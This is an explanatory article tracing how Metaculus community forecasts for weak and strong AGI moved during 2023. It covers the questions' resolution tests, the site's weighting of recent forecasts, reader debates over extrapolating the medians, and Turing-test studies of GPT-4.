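# Metaculus forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, January to December 2023

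## The two Metaculus questions and where they stood before 2023

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus, a public website where people forecast future events and are scored once the outcomes are clear. It has two questions about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), number 3479 on the site, opened on 18 January 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), number 5121, followed on 23 August 2020 with harder tests that include robotics. For short, these are the weak question and the strong question. People usually quote each question's community median, which is the date by which the combined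 forecast gives a 50% chance that someone will have announced such a system.

Anyone can sign up and submit a forecast, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, and nobody stakes money. Metaculus asks each person for probabilities and combines them, according to its *FAQ*. On a prediction market, by contrast, traders buy and sell shares in an outcome, and a trader who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. A Metaculus forecaster who thinks the median is badly off can only add one more forecast.

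On a date question, the forecaster draws a probability curve over the calendar rather than naming a single year. She uses one slider to place the peak and others to stretch or tilt the curve. She can combine up to five curves and give each a weight, which suits someone who thinks that AGI will come either by 2035 with present methods or only after a discovery late in the century. A table under the graph lists the dates by which her cumulative probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. She can also put probability beyond the end of the scale, which for the strong question means after 25 December 2199. A forecaster who expects AGI never to arrive can only put her probability there.

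The combined forecasts span a very wide range of dates, which a headline giving only the median leaves out. In a comparison of AI timelines, the research group Epoch AI recorded a Metaculus forecast with a 10% chance by 2025, a median of 2039 and a 90% chance by 2193.

### What would settle each question

For the weak question, one system must pass four tests that are easy for a typical college-educated person. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the question's full text. A reader quoted the same four tests on 25 March 2023 in a comment on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), so this wording was in force that spring.

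- The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest, with a silver award for success in text alone. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* glosses the standard as convincing the judges that the human is the AI.
- It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the WinoGrande data set, on which people also reach 90%. These are short puzzles about what a word refers to. If a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, the solver has to know that "it" is the trophy.
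- It must reach the 75th percentile of that year's human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The system has to work from images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems are fair game if they are arguably distinct from SAT exams.
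- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The Turing-test item would cause most of the trouble in 2023, when readers argued over whether GPT-4 had already passed it.

The strong question also has four tests, but it sets them at a level that at least some humans can complete, which is much harder than what a typical graduate finds easy. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has the text in its copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*

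- The system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files. "Adversarial" means that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and to unmask the machine. One well-designed demonstration is enough.
- It must have general robotic abilities. Given suitable hardware and instructions written for people, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, without help. Again one demonstration is enough.
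- It must answer questions across many fields, with at least 75% accuracy in every task and a 90% average over all tasks in a data set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, a collection of multiple-choice exams in subjects from law to physics.
- It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark named APPS. Only its first answer to each problem counts; it can't generate many programs and submit the best.

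Metaculus has since loosened the question-answering test. The February 2026 copy preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* still requires a 90% average but no longer requires at least 75% on every task. Neither copy shows when the change was made, so it is unclear which version forecasters saw at any given point in 2023.

Both questions require a single unified system, so a developer can't simply combine a chatbot, an exam solver and a game player. The system should be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or to report its progress aloud and name objects while it plays the game or builds the car. Under the criteria, this requirement is meant to exclude collections of specialized systems, not to add a test of introspection. It may be the hardest requirement to judge in practice, because the criteria include examples but no threshold.

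A direct demonstration resolves either question, and so does a confident, credible statement by the developers that an existing system could do everything on the list. Disputes over the weak question go to a majority vote of its author and two AI experts he chooses, and the strong question has a similar committee. The resolution date is the day a talk, paper or press release first describes the system and its abilities to the public, so a laboratory could have a qualifying system for months before that date.

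A system could in principle satisfy the strong question and still fail the weak one, because the strong question doesn't include the SAT or an Atari game. Neither question's criteria amount to AGI as most people use the word. In a comment on Leong (2022), *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, Ryan Carey warned readers that the weak question's criteria came down to one system doing four tasks that were "already almost solved", and that this would fall well short of automating all human work. The opposite complaint, that forecasters ignore the criteria and simply guess at AGI, came up again at the end of 2023.

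### How few people can move the median

Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person. It lines these up from oldest to newest and gives the forecast in position *n* a weight proportional to

$$w(n) \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

before combining them. A good record earns a forecaster no extra weight in this aggregate. (Metaculus used to calculate a second one, the Metaculus Prediction, that did take past accuracy into account; the medians here are all community medians.)

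Newer forecasts count for much more in the community prediction. With 298 forecasters, the newest forecast has about 1.6 times the weight of the one 17 places behind it and more than ten million times the weight of the oldest. As a rule of thumb, Metaculus says that about √*N* of a question's *N* forecasters must forecast or update to change the community prediction substantially. That is about 17 people for 298 forecasters and about 27 for 747.

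The rule follows from the formula, which gives the newest 17 of 298 forecasts roughly two-fifths of the total weight, although they come from under 6% of the people. The newest 27 of 747 carry about the same share, from under 4%. A group with that much weight can't determine the median alone, but it will move the median far if its members lean the same way.

A sudden move therefore mostly reflects the people who forecast recently. They may be regulars who changed their minds after reading the news, or newcomers who heard about the question because of the news and had short timelines all along. The forecaster count doesn't separate the two, since it includes everyone who has ever forecast and doesn't show who updated last week. Someone who forecast 2050 in 2020 and still believes it, but hasn't come back to the question, has almost no influence left. In *Now you can reaffirm your predictions*,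 Metaculus encouraged people to re-enter forecasts they still held, to improve its aggregates.

Old forecasts remain active. Metaculus now withdraws a forecast by default if it isn't renewed within 10% of the question's lifetime, but the weak question runs from 2020 to 2200, so a forecast on it can go 18 years without renewal.

### The medians from 2020 to October 2022

The weak question's median swung widely in 2020 and 2021. The Decoder, a technology news site, later compared the early 2020 forecast with one from 2023, and its comparison implies that the median was around 2051 in early 2020. The median had dropped to 2032 by August 2020, according to Greg Colbourn in a comment under Leong's post, and had risen to 2047 by October 2021.

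In April 2022, a reader commenting under Leong's post observed that the "AGI community median" had moved from 2043 to 2039 within a week, on a question with 298 forecasters. This was the weak question, though people at the time often called it just the AGI question. The forecaster count is consistent with this, since Basil Halperin, commenting under the same post, reported that the weak question went from 284 to 354 forecasters over the month to 12 April. Another reader pointed out that a stronger version of the question had dates about a decade later.

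The median date kept moving earlier for weeks. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), an issue of the blogger Scott Alexander's forecasting column, reported a median of 2033. A second blogger logged readings in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) and saw the date jump from November to June 2032 in under three hours on the afternoon of 19 April.

| Date of reading | Median, weak question | Source |
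|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | comment under Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | comment under Leong |
| early April 2022 | 2043, then 2039 | reader's comment |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | Alexander |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
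| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | Hadshar (below) |

The median fell 19 years between its peak in October 2021 and the end of October 2022. About 15 years of that drop came after the start of April 2022, including 11 in April alone.

Alexander offered two possible explanations for the April drop without choosing between them. The first was three AI results that coincided with it: DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions; PaLM, a large language model; and Chinchilla, a paper suggesting that developers had been training their models inefficiently. He wasn't convinced that these were bigger news than four or five other results of the previous decade, and found it odd that they should halve the forecast time remaining. The second was an information cascade. Many of the forecasters read LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had posted a despairing essay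 there about humanity's chances early that month.

Halperin asked whether the number was moving because earlier forecasters had changed their views or because new forecasters with short timelines had joined. The 70 people who joined in that month were about four times as many as the square-root rule requires. If their forecasts were all more recent than everyone else's, they carried about 87% of the weight on 12 April. That is an upper limit, because regulars were presumably updating too. Still, the published medians and counts can't rule out that the whole drop happened without any earlier forecaster changing their mind.

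The forecasters had not expected the fall. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first AGI* (2020) was a side question about what date the site's best forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. When it closed in late April, its 81 participants had a median of May 2035, with a 25% chance of a date before May 2031. The best forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030. The side question opened before the strong question existed, so it presumably referred to the weak one. If so, the best forecasters' date was about a year later than the crowd's median, which was then March 2029.

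There are fewer readings of the strong question from these years. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one reader plotted the question's whole history. Another, gwern, saw an upside-down V, with the date moving later through 2021 and then dropping sharply. He was puzzled that the turn seemed to come around December 2021, before the results that people usually credit. A third reader thought the data too noisy to identify the month of the turn, and saw one steep revision in early 2022 with little clear movement after that. The data were certainly noisy. One forecaster recorded a median of 28 June 2036 in July 2022 and of 30 July 2043 that September.

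According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the weak question's median was 2028 and the strong question's was 2040 on 31 October 2022. She recorded them for comparison with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people spend four months on questions about catastrophic risk. The tournament's question on advanced AI combined the strong question's conversation, knowledge and coding tests with the weak question's Atari game, but didn't require a robot to build a model car. Although this should have made it easier than the strong question, the tournament's superforecasters, people with proven records on shorter-range questions, gave a median of 2060, twenty years later than Metaculus's median for the strong question. The tournament's experts gave 2046. The choice of forecasters can evidently affect the date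 more than the robot requirement does.

OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after those readings, on 30 November 2022. On 9 December the weak question's median was 30 October 2027, between two and fourteen months earlier than at the end of October, depending on when in 2028 the earlier median fell. The blogger who kept the log wondered in *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) whether ChatGPT had changed the forecast, and concluded that any effect was small.

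## January to March 2023: from ChatGPT's aftermath to GPT-4 and the pause letter

Nobody seems to have published a dated reading of either question between 9 December 2022 and 24 March 2023. Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), an overview published on 7 February, gives a median of 2040 from 315 forecasters for the strong question, but that figure is from November 2022. It almost certainly predates ChatGPT's release on the last day of that month and so doesn't reflect how forecasters reacted to it.

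Another forecasting team, Samotsvety, met on 21 January to update its AI timelines for a review by Epoch AI. Its track record is mostly on geopolitics and technology questions that resolve within a year. Eight members gave forecasts. On average they put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030 (30% by the geometric mean), 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Individual answers for 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%. The years by which members gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041.

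That average is close to Metaculus's 2040, but the two groups were forecasting different things. For Samotsvety, AGI arrives when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who answers knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and can consult experts. To pass, the system must convince at least half the judges that it is more human than at least a third of the human participants. The members had instructions to follow the spirit of this definition rather than the letter. The definition requires no robot, programming test or public announcement, so its date should be earlier than the strong question's.

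Samotsvety's update is more useful as evidence of a change of mind. In late 2022 the group had given a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. A straight line between its new figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 50% by late 2042, a bigger rise than the group suggested when it called the old forecast "a bit lower" than the new one. Nearly the same people took part both times, so newcomers can't account for much of the rise. Members cited more time to think through the arguments, more attention to how progress might go year by year, hours spent with current AI systems, and news that Microsoft was discussing a further investment in OpenAI. They didn't single out ChatGPT.

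### The reading of 24 March

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, then issued an open letter with the date 22 March. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. (Anthony Aguirre of Metaculus is also a co-founder of the institute.)

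On 24 March Leong reported that the weak median was a little over two years away and the strong median about ten, which puts them around mid-2025 and 2033. He gave no exact dates or forecaster counts. The weak median had moved earlier by more than two years since the previous reading on 9 December, and the strong median by about seven years since its previous reading in November.

Neither figure separates the effect of GPT-4 from that of the letter. That would require medians from just before 14 March, from the following week and from after the letter, but Leong gives only one, from after the dates of both GPT-4 and the letter. The letter is an unlikely cause because it seems to have become public only around 28 March, several days after his post. GPT-4 is a more likely cause, but the forecasters had also had almost four months with ChatGPT. By 25 March, a commenter under Leong's post was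 also citing Microsoft's claim to have found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4.

VictorLi's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the median forecast for weak AGI was 18 October 2025. This may have been during these months, but without the market's opening date, the forecast can't be placed in order with the other events.

### Extrapolating the strong median

Gabe M was the reader who plotted the strong question's whole history under Leong's post. He put the date of each forecast on the horizontal axis and the predicted year of AGI on the vertical, then fitted a straight line. It fell by 5.5 years per calendar year. He also drew the diagonal on which the predicted date is simply today's date. Where the lines cross, forecasters would be saying that AGI is due now, and they crossed at 2025.77, or 9 October 2025. (His first download of the data had given a slope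 of 6.5 and a crossing in June 2025.)

With the slope and the crossing point one can reconstruct the line. For a forecast made at time *t*, in years, the fitted median is

$$m(t) = 2025.77 + 5.5\,(2025.77 - t)$$

On 24 March 2023, *t* was about 2023.23, so the line implied a median of 2039.7, while the actual median was about 2033. Starting from the actual median would have changed the answer a lot. That median was about ten years away. If it kept falling by 5.5 years per year while the calendar advanced by one, the gap would shrink by 6.5 years per year and close in about 18 months, in the autumn of 2024.

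The line fits poorly because the median was moving later in 2021. gwern, who had noticed the upside-down V in the plot, suggested fitting two lines with a break between them. Gabe M took the simpler approach of refitting the line to forecasts from 2022 onward. On the new line, the forecast date moved 16 years earlier per year and would coincide with the current date on 31 October 2023, then seven months away. The table compares both lines with medians recorded by other people. The fitted values are calculated from Gabe M's rounded slopes.

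| Date of forecast | Recorded strong median | Line through all data | Line from 2022 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 2058 (Our World in Data) | spring 2045 | late 2049 |
| July 2022 | 2040 (Our World in Data) | mid-2043 | mid-2044 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 (Hadshar) | late 2041 | late 2039 |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2033 (Leong) | late 2039 | mid-2033 |

The 2022 line is close to the last two readings, although its prediction was the more extreme of the two. It also doesn't match the uneven fall in the recorded median, which dropped 18 years between March and July 2022 and was the same in October as in July.

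The commenter dsj saw one steep revision in the plot and then little movement, and warned that the choice of model "can sometimes preordain the conclusion". Fitting a straight line through a single large drop makes it look like a steady decline that can be extended indefinitely. The recorded medians for 2022 support dsj's reading. The drop to about 2033 by March 2023 is harder to call flat, although the median had moved later by about as much in the summer of 2022. The commenter suggested chain-of-thought prompting as the cause of the big drop. This technique, which gets better answers from language models by having them write out intermediate steps, was attracting attention around the turn of the year.

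Both crossing dates passed without AGI. At the end of October 2025, three weeks after the later one, the strong question was still open on Metaculus, with a median of June 2033, almost the same as in March 2023. If the median had fallen by 5.5 years per year, it would have moved 14 years earlier over that period.

### Why a sound forecast shouldn't drift predictably

Extending the line assumes that forecasters will keep erring in the same direction. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) later charted the strong question with two continuations, one if the forecast is well tuned and another if the "forecast error" continues.

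A forecaster who knows which way her forecast will move has a reason to move it now. For the probability of AGI by a fixed year this is a theorem. Let *P*<sub>t</sub> be her probability at time *t* that AGI will arrive by 2040, given everything she knows at that time, *I*<sub>t</sub>. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1} \mid I_t] = P_t$$

The probability she expects to give next year, on average, has to equal the one she gives this year. If she gives 40% now and feels sure that she'll give 60% in a year, she already has grounds for 60%.

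The rule allows a forecaster to expect that her forecast will probably rise. She can be at 40% today and expect an 80% chance of being at 45% next year, as long as she also expects a 20% chance of dropping to 20%. Several small rises in a row are therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting, because she may have balanced them against a small chance of a large fall that didn't happen.

A median date doesn't have to obey any such rule. Suppose she gives a 45% chance to AGI in 2030 and a 55% chance to AGI in 2060, so her median is 2060. Next year she will learn the result of an important experiment. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it will raise her probability for 2030 to 55%, and a 20% chance that it will cut it to 5%. Those average out at 45%, as they should. But her median will probably move to 2030, and the expected value of next year's median is 2036. She can therefore predict today,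 without any error in her reasoning, that her median will probably fall by 30 years.

So the fall in the strong median doesn't prove that anyone was forecasting badly. But believing Gabe M's crossing date does constrain a forecaster's probabilities for fixed years. If the median caught up with the calendar in October 2025, that would mean at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. By the rule, someone who was certain in March 2023 that this would happen, and who expected to agree with the median when it did, would already have had to give AGI by 2030 at least a 50% chance, so her own median couldn't have been 2033.

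The theorem is also about one person's beliefs, whereas a crowd's median can drift simply because different people are forecasting.

A commenter under Leong's post answered a version of this complaint, which he often saw as advice to "update all the way". The argument was that people following the field three years earlier could have seen GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 coming, so the models' release shouldn't have changed anyone's views. He replied that most people had no access to the earlier models, and that AI news sounded as breathless as cryptocurrency scams. In his view, people without that access could tell that GPT-4 worked, unlike IBM's Watson, only by using it, so their evidence was a few months old.

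This is a fair defense of people who were surprised by how good the models were. It is a weaker defense of regular forecasters, at least if they were reacting only to GPT-4's existence. Hadshar quotes a tournament team that was already reasoning from rumors about GPT-4 in 2022. A forecaster who expected a strong GPT-4 should have accounted for it in her dates before March, and then changed them only in proportion to how much better or worse the model was than she expected.

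### Do the medians contradict each other?

Christopher King, another reader, thought the forecasts were plainly inconsistent. A third Metaculus question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), covers the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. King reported a median of 42.6 months, about three and a half years. Leong's medians for weak and strong AGI were about eight years apart. If superintelligence can't come before strong AGI, the time from weak AGI to superintelligence should be at least as long as the time from weak to strong AGI.

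Teerth Aloke replied that the questions had different criteria. King agreed that they did, but held that the criteria still implied his inequality.

Aloke's reply has some merit. A superintelligent system without suitable hardware might not be able to show right away that it can pass the strong question's model-car test. But a credible statement from its developers would be enough, so this would hardly explain a delay of several years.

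King's arithmetic is the bigger problem. He compared the median of a difference with the difference between two medians, and these need not be equal. Take a forecaster who considers three scenarios equally likely, and who assumes for simplicity that strong AGI and superintelligence arrive together:

| Scenario | Weak AGI | Strong AGI and superintelligence | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system scrapes through the weak tests early, and the rest is slow | 2024 | 2050 | 26 years |
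| Early and fast | 2025 | 2028 | 3 years |
| Later but fast | 2030 | 2033 | 3 years |
| **Median of the column** | **2025** | **2033** | **3 years** |

Her medians for weak and strong AGI are eight years apart, like Leong's, and her forecasts are consistent even though her median wait between the two is three years.

Subtracting one mean date from another gives the mean wait between them, though the same is not generally true of medians. The means here would differ greatly from the medians because the forecast for the wait has a long tail. In November 2024, casens's question had a median of 42.2 months, quartiles of 12 and 142 months, and a 10.7% chance of a wait longer than 600 months. Even if all the probability in each range between these figures sat at the range's lower end, the mean wait would be 98 months, a little over eight years. The distribution in March 2023 may have had a different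 shape, but its median was nearly the same.

King's comparison therefore doesn't establish an inconsistency, though there could still be one, since different people answer the three questions and their combined forecasts may not be consistent. The mismatch has shrunk over time. In late October 2025 the weak and strong medians were about 68 months apart, while the median wait was 33 months. Some time after 15 May 2026, the weak median was 3 September 2027 and the strong median was 8 November 2030, a gap of 38 months, while the median wait was 28 months.

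### The fire alarm and a forecast against AGI

Leong found the new dates concerning and asked whether they might be the fire alarm for AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that no event would serve as one. He thought a fire alarm matters less as evidence of a fire than as a signal that lets everyone leave the building without looking foolish.

Ben Pace answered that a Metaculus median obviously couldn't serve as an alarm, since most governments don't know that Metaculus exists. Akram Choudhary objected that an alarm keeps buzzing even if everyone in the room is deaf. Pace replied that on LessWrong the analogy is specifically about the alarm's effect on people. If so, the forecast's accuracy is irrelevant, and the pause letter comes closer to an alarm than either median because it asked named parties to do something.

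AnthonyC thought that there are many alarms and that no one can tell which will be the last. He noted that people in offices routinely ignore real alarms. Greg Colbourn, commenting on Leong's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the alarm first rang with DeepMind in 2017 or OpenAI in 2020. Lech Mazur suggested that governments might be more likely to notice a YouGov poll from early April, in which 46% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race.

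On 26 March a forum user named titotal disagreed in a comment under Leong's piece, forecasting that AGI would not arrive in the next ten years. He expected a bubble like the dot-com boom, which would deflate once people found that deep learning does badly without enormous data sets and fails to catch on where errors cause serious damage, as with self-driving cars. He thought people would keep using AI for what it does well, but that AGI was at least decades away and would need new concepts, several orders of magnitude more computing power, or both.

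This was a milder challenge to the strong question than it sounds. Ten years from that day is March 2033, and a median of about 2033 means that the Metaculus crowd also gave roughly even odds to no AGI by then. The disagreement was over how confident to be and about the decades after 2033.

In November 2025 another user, Yarrow Bouchard, wrote that it was too early to judge the bubble but that the prediction looked good. The prediction looked less safe in September 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Others disagreed. ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, whose reasoning benchmark Brockman had cited, saw meaningful progress in the model but didn't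 claim it was AGI. titotal had given no criteria for AGI, so his forecast can't be used to decide who is right.

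## April to September 2023: whether GPT-4 already met the criteria, and how far to trust the forecasts

In the spring or early summer of 2023, the median forecast was January 2026 for the weak question, from 747 forecasters, and October 2031 for the strong question, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The article mentions Microsoft's remarks about GPT-4, so it dates from no earlier than late March, and the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted its opening under the same title on 18 July.

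Compared with Leong's figures of 24 March, the weak median had moved about half a year later and the strong median about a year earlier. Those figures were rounded, so neither shift means much, but the weak median had at least stopped falling.

The Decoder reported that the weak median had come forward by about 25 years since early 2020, and that the strong median had "again" come forward by about 25 years, within a single year. This could be misread as saying that both moved that far in a year. By the article's dates, the weak median had moved from October 2042 to January 2026, about 17 years.

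Even that holds only if "a year ago" is read loosely. A weak median of 2042 and a strong median of 2057 fit the readings from around the start of April 2022, just before both fell steeply. By July 2022 the weak median was already March 2029, and the strong median was 2036 or 2040, depending on who recorded it. Measured from July, the weak median moved about three years and the strong median between five and nine.

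More than half of the weak question's 747 forecasters had also joined after 12 April 2022, when it had 354. If none of those 354 had updated their forecasts since, Metaculus's weighting formula would have given them a combined weight of little more than 0.01% of the total.

Three events in these months might have moved the forecasts. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July, and Meta released Llama 2 a week later. None of the readings above shows a move after any of these events, but only readings taken shortly before and after each date could show an effect, and The Decoder's figures may predate all three.

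### The argument over GPT-4

Under Leong's March post, Jonathan Yan asked why people were still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had already seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, which he thought was more than "weak" implied. Erich Grunewald answered that people were forecasting when the question's four tests would be met, not weak AGI itself, and he pasted the tests into the thread.

That answers Yan's question, since nobody had shown GPT-4 passing all four. But somebody might still have been able to build a qualifying system from what already existed. One reader reasoned that if OpenAI could, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when anyone would find it worthwhile to do so.

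Others thought the Turing test was still out of reach. In May 2023 a reader who had looked up the rules of the Loebner Prize argued that the test was the hardest of the four criteria because it was the only adversarial one. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a judge who finds a weakness can keep pressing on it. GPT-4 was bad at most board games, for example, and a judge could play one with it over text.

The contest's rules support this. Until 2018 the finals had four judges, four bots and four people. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one bot and one person for 25 minutes, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. Mitsuku, which won bronze in 2018, fell far short of that. Its creator, Steve Worswick, noted that a bot can also fail by being too capable, for example by giving the exact population of Norway, which few people know.

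In May 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance of a qualifying system by July 2024. The same reader found it hard to imagine how this could happen. Another suggested he imagine AI taking over AI software research by then, and said this would matter more and would soon lead to systems that could pass a Turing test anyway.

The first reader thought this route might be possible in the longer run but was even less likely by July 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just said that the company wouldn't start training GPT-5 for six months. If training took four months and testing six, GPT-5 couldn't come out before September 2024. Automating research also looked harder than building a bot that passes for an ordinary person, since such a bot doesn't have to be a brilliant researcher.

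The question had not resolved by the end of July 2024. That was the likely outcome under the reader's 25% forecast, so it doesn't show that 25% was the right probability.

### What the Turing tests found

Later that year, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) provided some direct evidence. Members of the public chatted with a single unknown partner for up to five minutes and decided whether it was a person. Jones and Bergen analyzed 4,730 games. Players judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be a person in 49.7% of 855 games. The figure was 66% for real people, 20% for the best version of GPT-3.5, and 22% for ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows scripted rules.

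GPT-4's pass rate depended heavily on the prompt. With the worst prompt, it passed in only 6% of games, though just 18 games used that prompt. The best prompt instructed the model to be young, sassy and terse, to misspell words, and to admit to being bad at mathematics, which supports Worswick's point about Norway.

A pass rate of 49.7% looks like half the judges, but the two formats aren't equivalent. Jones and Bergen's players could call every partner human if they liked, whereas a Loebner judge had one bot and one person to tell apart. A standard model from psychology gives a rough conversion. Suppose that each conversation leaves the judge with an impression of humanness that varies along a bell curve, with the same spread for GPT-4 as for people, and that a judge with two partners picks the one who made the stronger impression. The chance of picking GPT-4 is then

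$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z(0.497) - z(0.66)}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.38$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is its inverse. If four judges decide independently, the bot fools at least two of them with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^4 - 4p(1-p)^3$$

For *p* = 0.38 this is about 49%, so GPT-4 would have won silver about half the time if Loebner judges were as easy to fool as Jones and Bergen's players. The judges were almost certainly harder to fool, because they were experts with 25 minutes per round. Jones and Bergen's games lasted three and a quarter minutes on average, and they found that players got better at spotting AI the more games they played and the more they knew about language models.

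By the same formula, a system that imitated a person perfectly (*p* = 0.5) would still miss silver in a four-judge contest 31% of the time. The weak question requires a system to pass "reliably", and a single contest of this size couldn't establish whether a system does.

By 2025 the results were much stronger. People judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges*, and Jones reported that this was significantly more often than they judged actual people to be human. They judged GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, to be human 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA. A bot that each of four judges picked 73% of the time would win silver in about 94% of contests. It is uncertain whether expert judges with more time would pick GPT-4.5 that often, and the Loebner Prize can no longer test this because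 it ended around 2020.

### Three tests out of four

On 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four tests as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game.

These are three different models, but the question requires one system that can do everything. A newer model can presumably do whatever GPT-3 could, but someone has to demonstrate it or the developers have to state it. The tally, at least as Blockchain.News relayed it, is also imprecise about the thresholds. It gives the SAT requirement as a score of 75%, when the criterion is the 75th percentile of students, and it includes no Winograd score to compare with the required 90%. One trader in the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the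 end of 2025?* had anticipated the problem and bet against, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that, in his view, OpenAI had reached AGI. He didn't say that a system could pass these tests, so his remark doesn't settle the matter. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that he had named no definition, test or threshold. For Turing's imitation game, it could cite results only from earlier GPT models, not GPT-6 Astra.

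Metaculus still listed the weak question as open in June 2026, and it seems no resolution has been reported since. The table adds two readings from the question's page, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The quartiles are the dates by which the combined forecast gives a 25% and a 75% chance that such a system will have been devised.

| Date of reading | Weak median | Years away | Quartiles | Forecasters | Source |
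|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | a little over 2 | not given | not given | Leong |
| by 18 July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 to 2.8 | not given | 747 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 1.8 | September 2025, May 2029 | 1,581 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 | December 2025, May 2030 | 1,663 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2.0 | November 2026, March 2032 | about 1,700 | Metaculus |

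(The other reading from mid-2026 or later, 3 September 2027, is nearly ten months earlier than the last one here.)

In these readings, the forecast date for weak AGI was always about two or three years away. This pattern can be reasonable, because someone who thinks each year brings a 29% chance of a qualifying announcement will keep giving a median two years ahead until one comes. On that view, the chance of no announcement between March 2023 and June 2026 was about one in three, so the forecasters may have been a little unlucky.

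The forecasters may also have misjudged what would determine the date. AI improved enormously over those three years, but the test left on Mollick's list is a 1984 video game, which a laboratory has little commercial reason to teach its chatbot. The best explanation may be the one a reader gave in 2023, that the date depended on someone finding it worthwhile.

### How well Metaculus had forecast AI before

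Guy Raveh downvoted Leong's post because he thought Metaculus forecasts of AGI were no more reliable than tossing a coin to decide whether AGI will come in one period or another. Gabriel Mukobi objected that spreading the probability evenly over all future years would obviously be worse. Mukobi saw the medians as rough averages of what informed people think, and he thought their changes were worth following, though the medians were not worth deferring to.

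In the same thread, Vasco Grilo gave mean Brier scores for Metaculus questions that had already resolved. A perfect Brier score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Metaculus Prediction is the site's former accuracy-weighted aggregate.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
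| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 0.133 |

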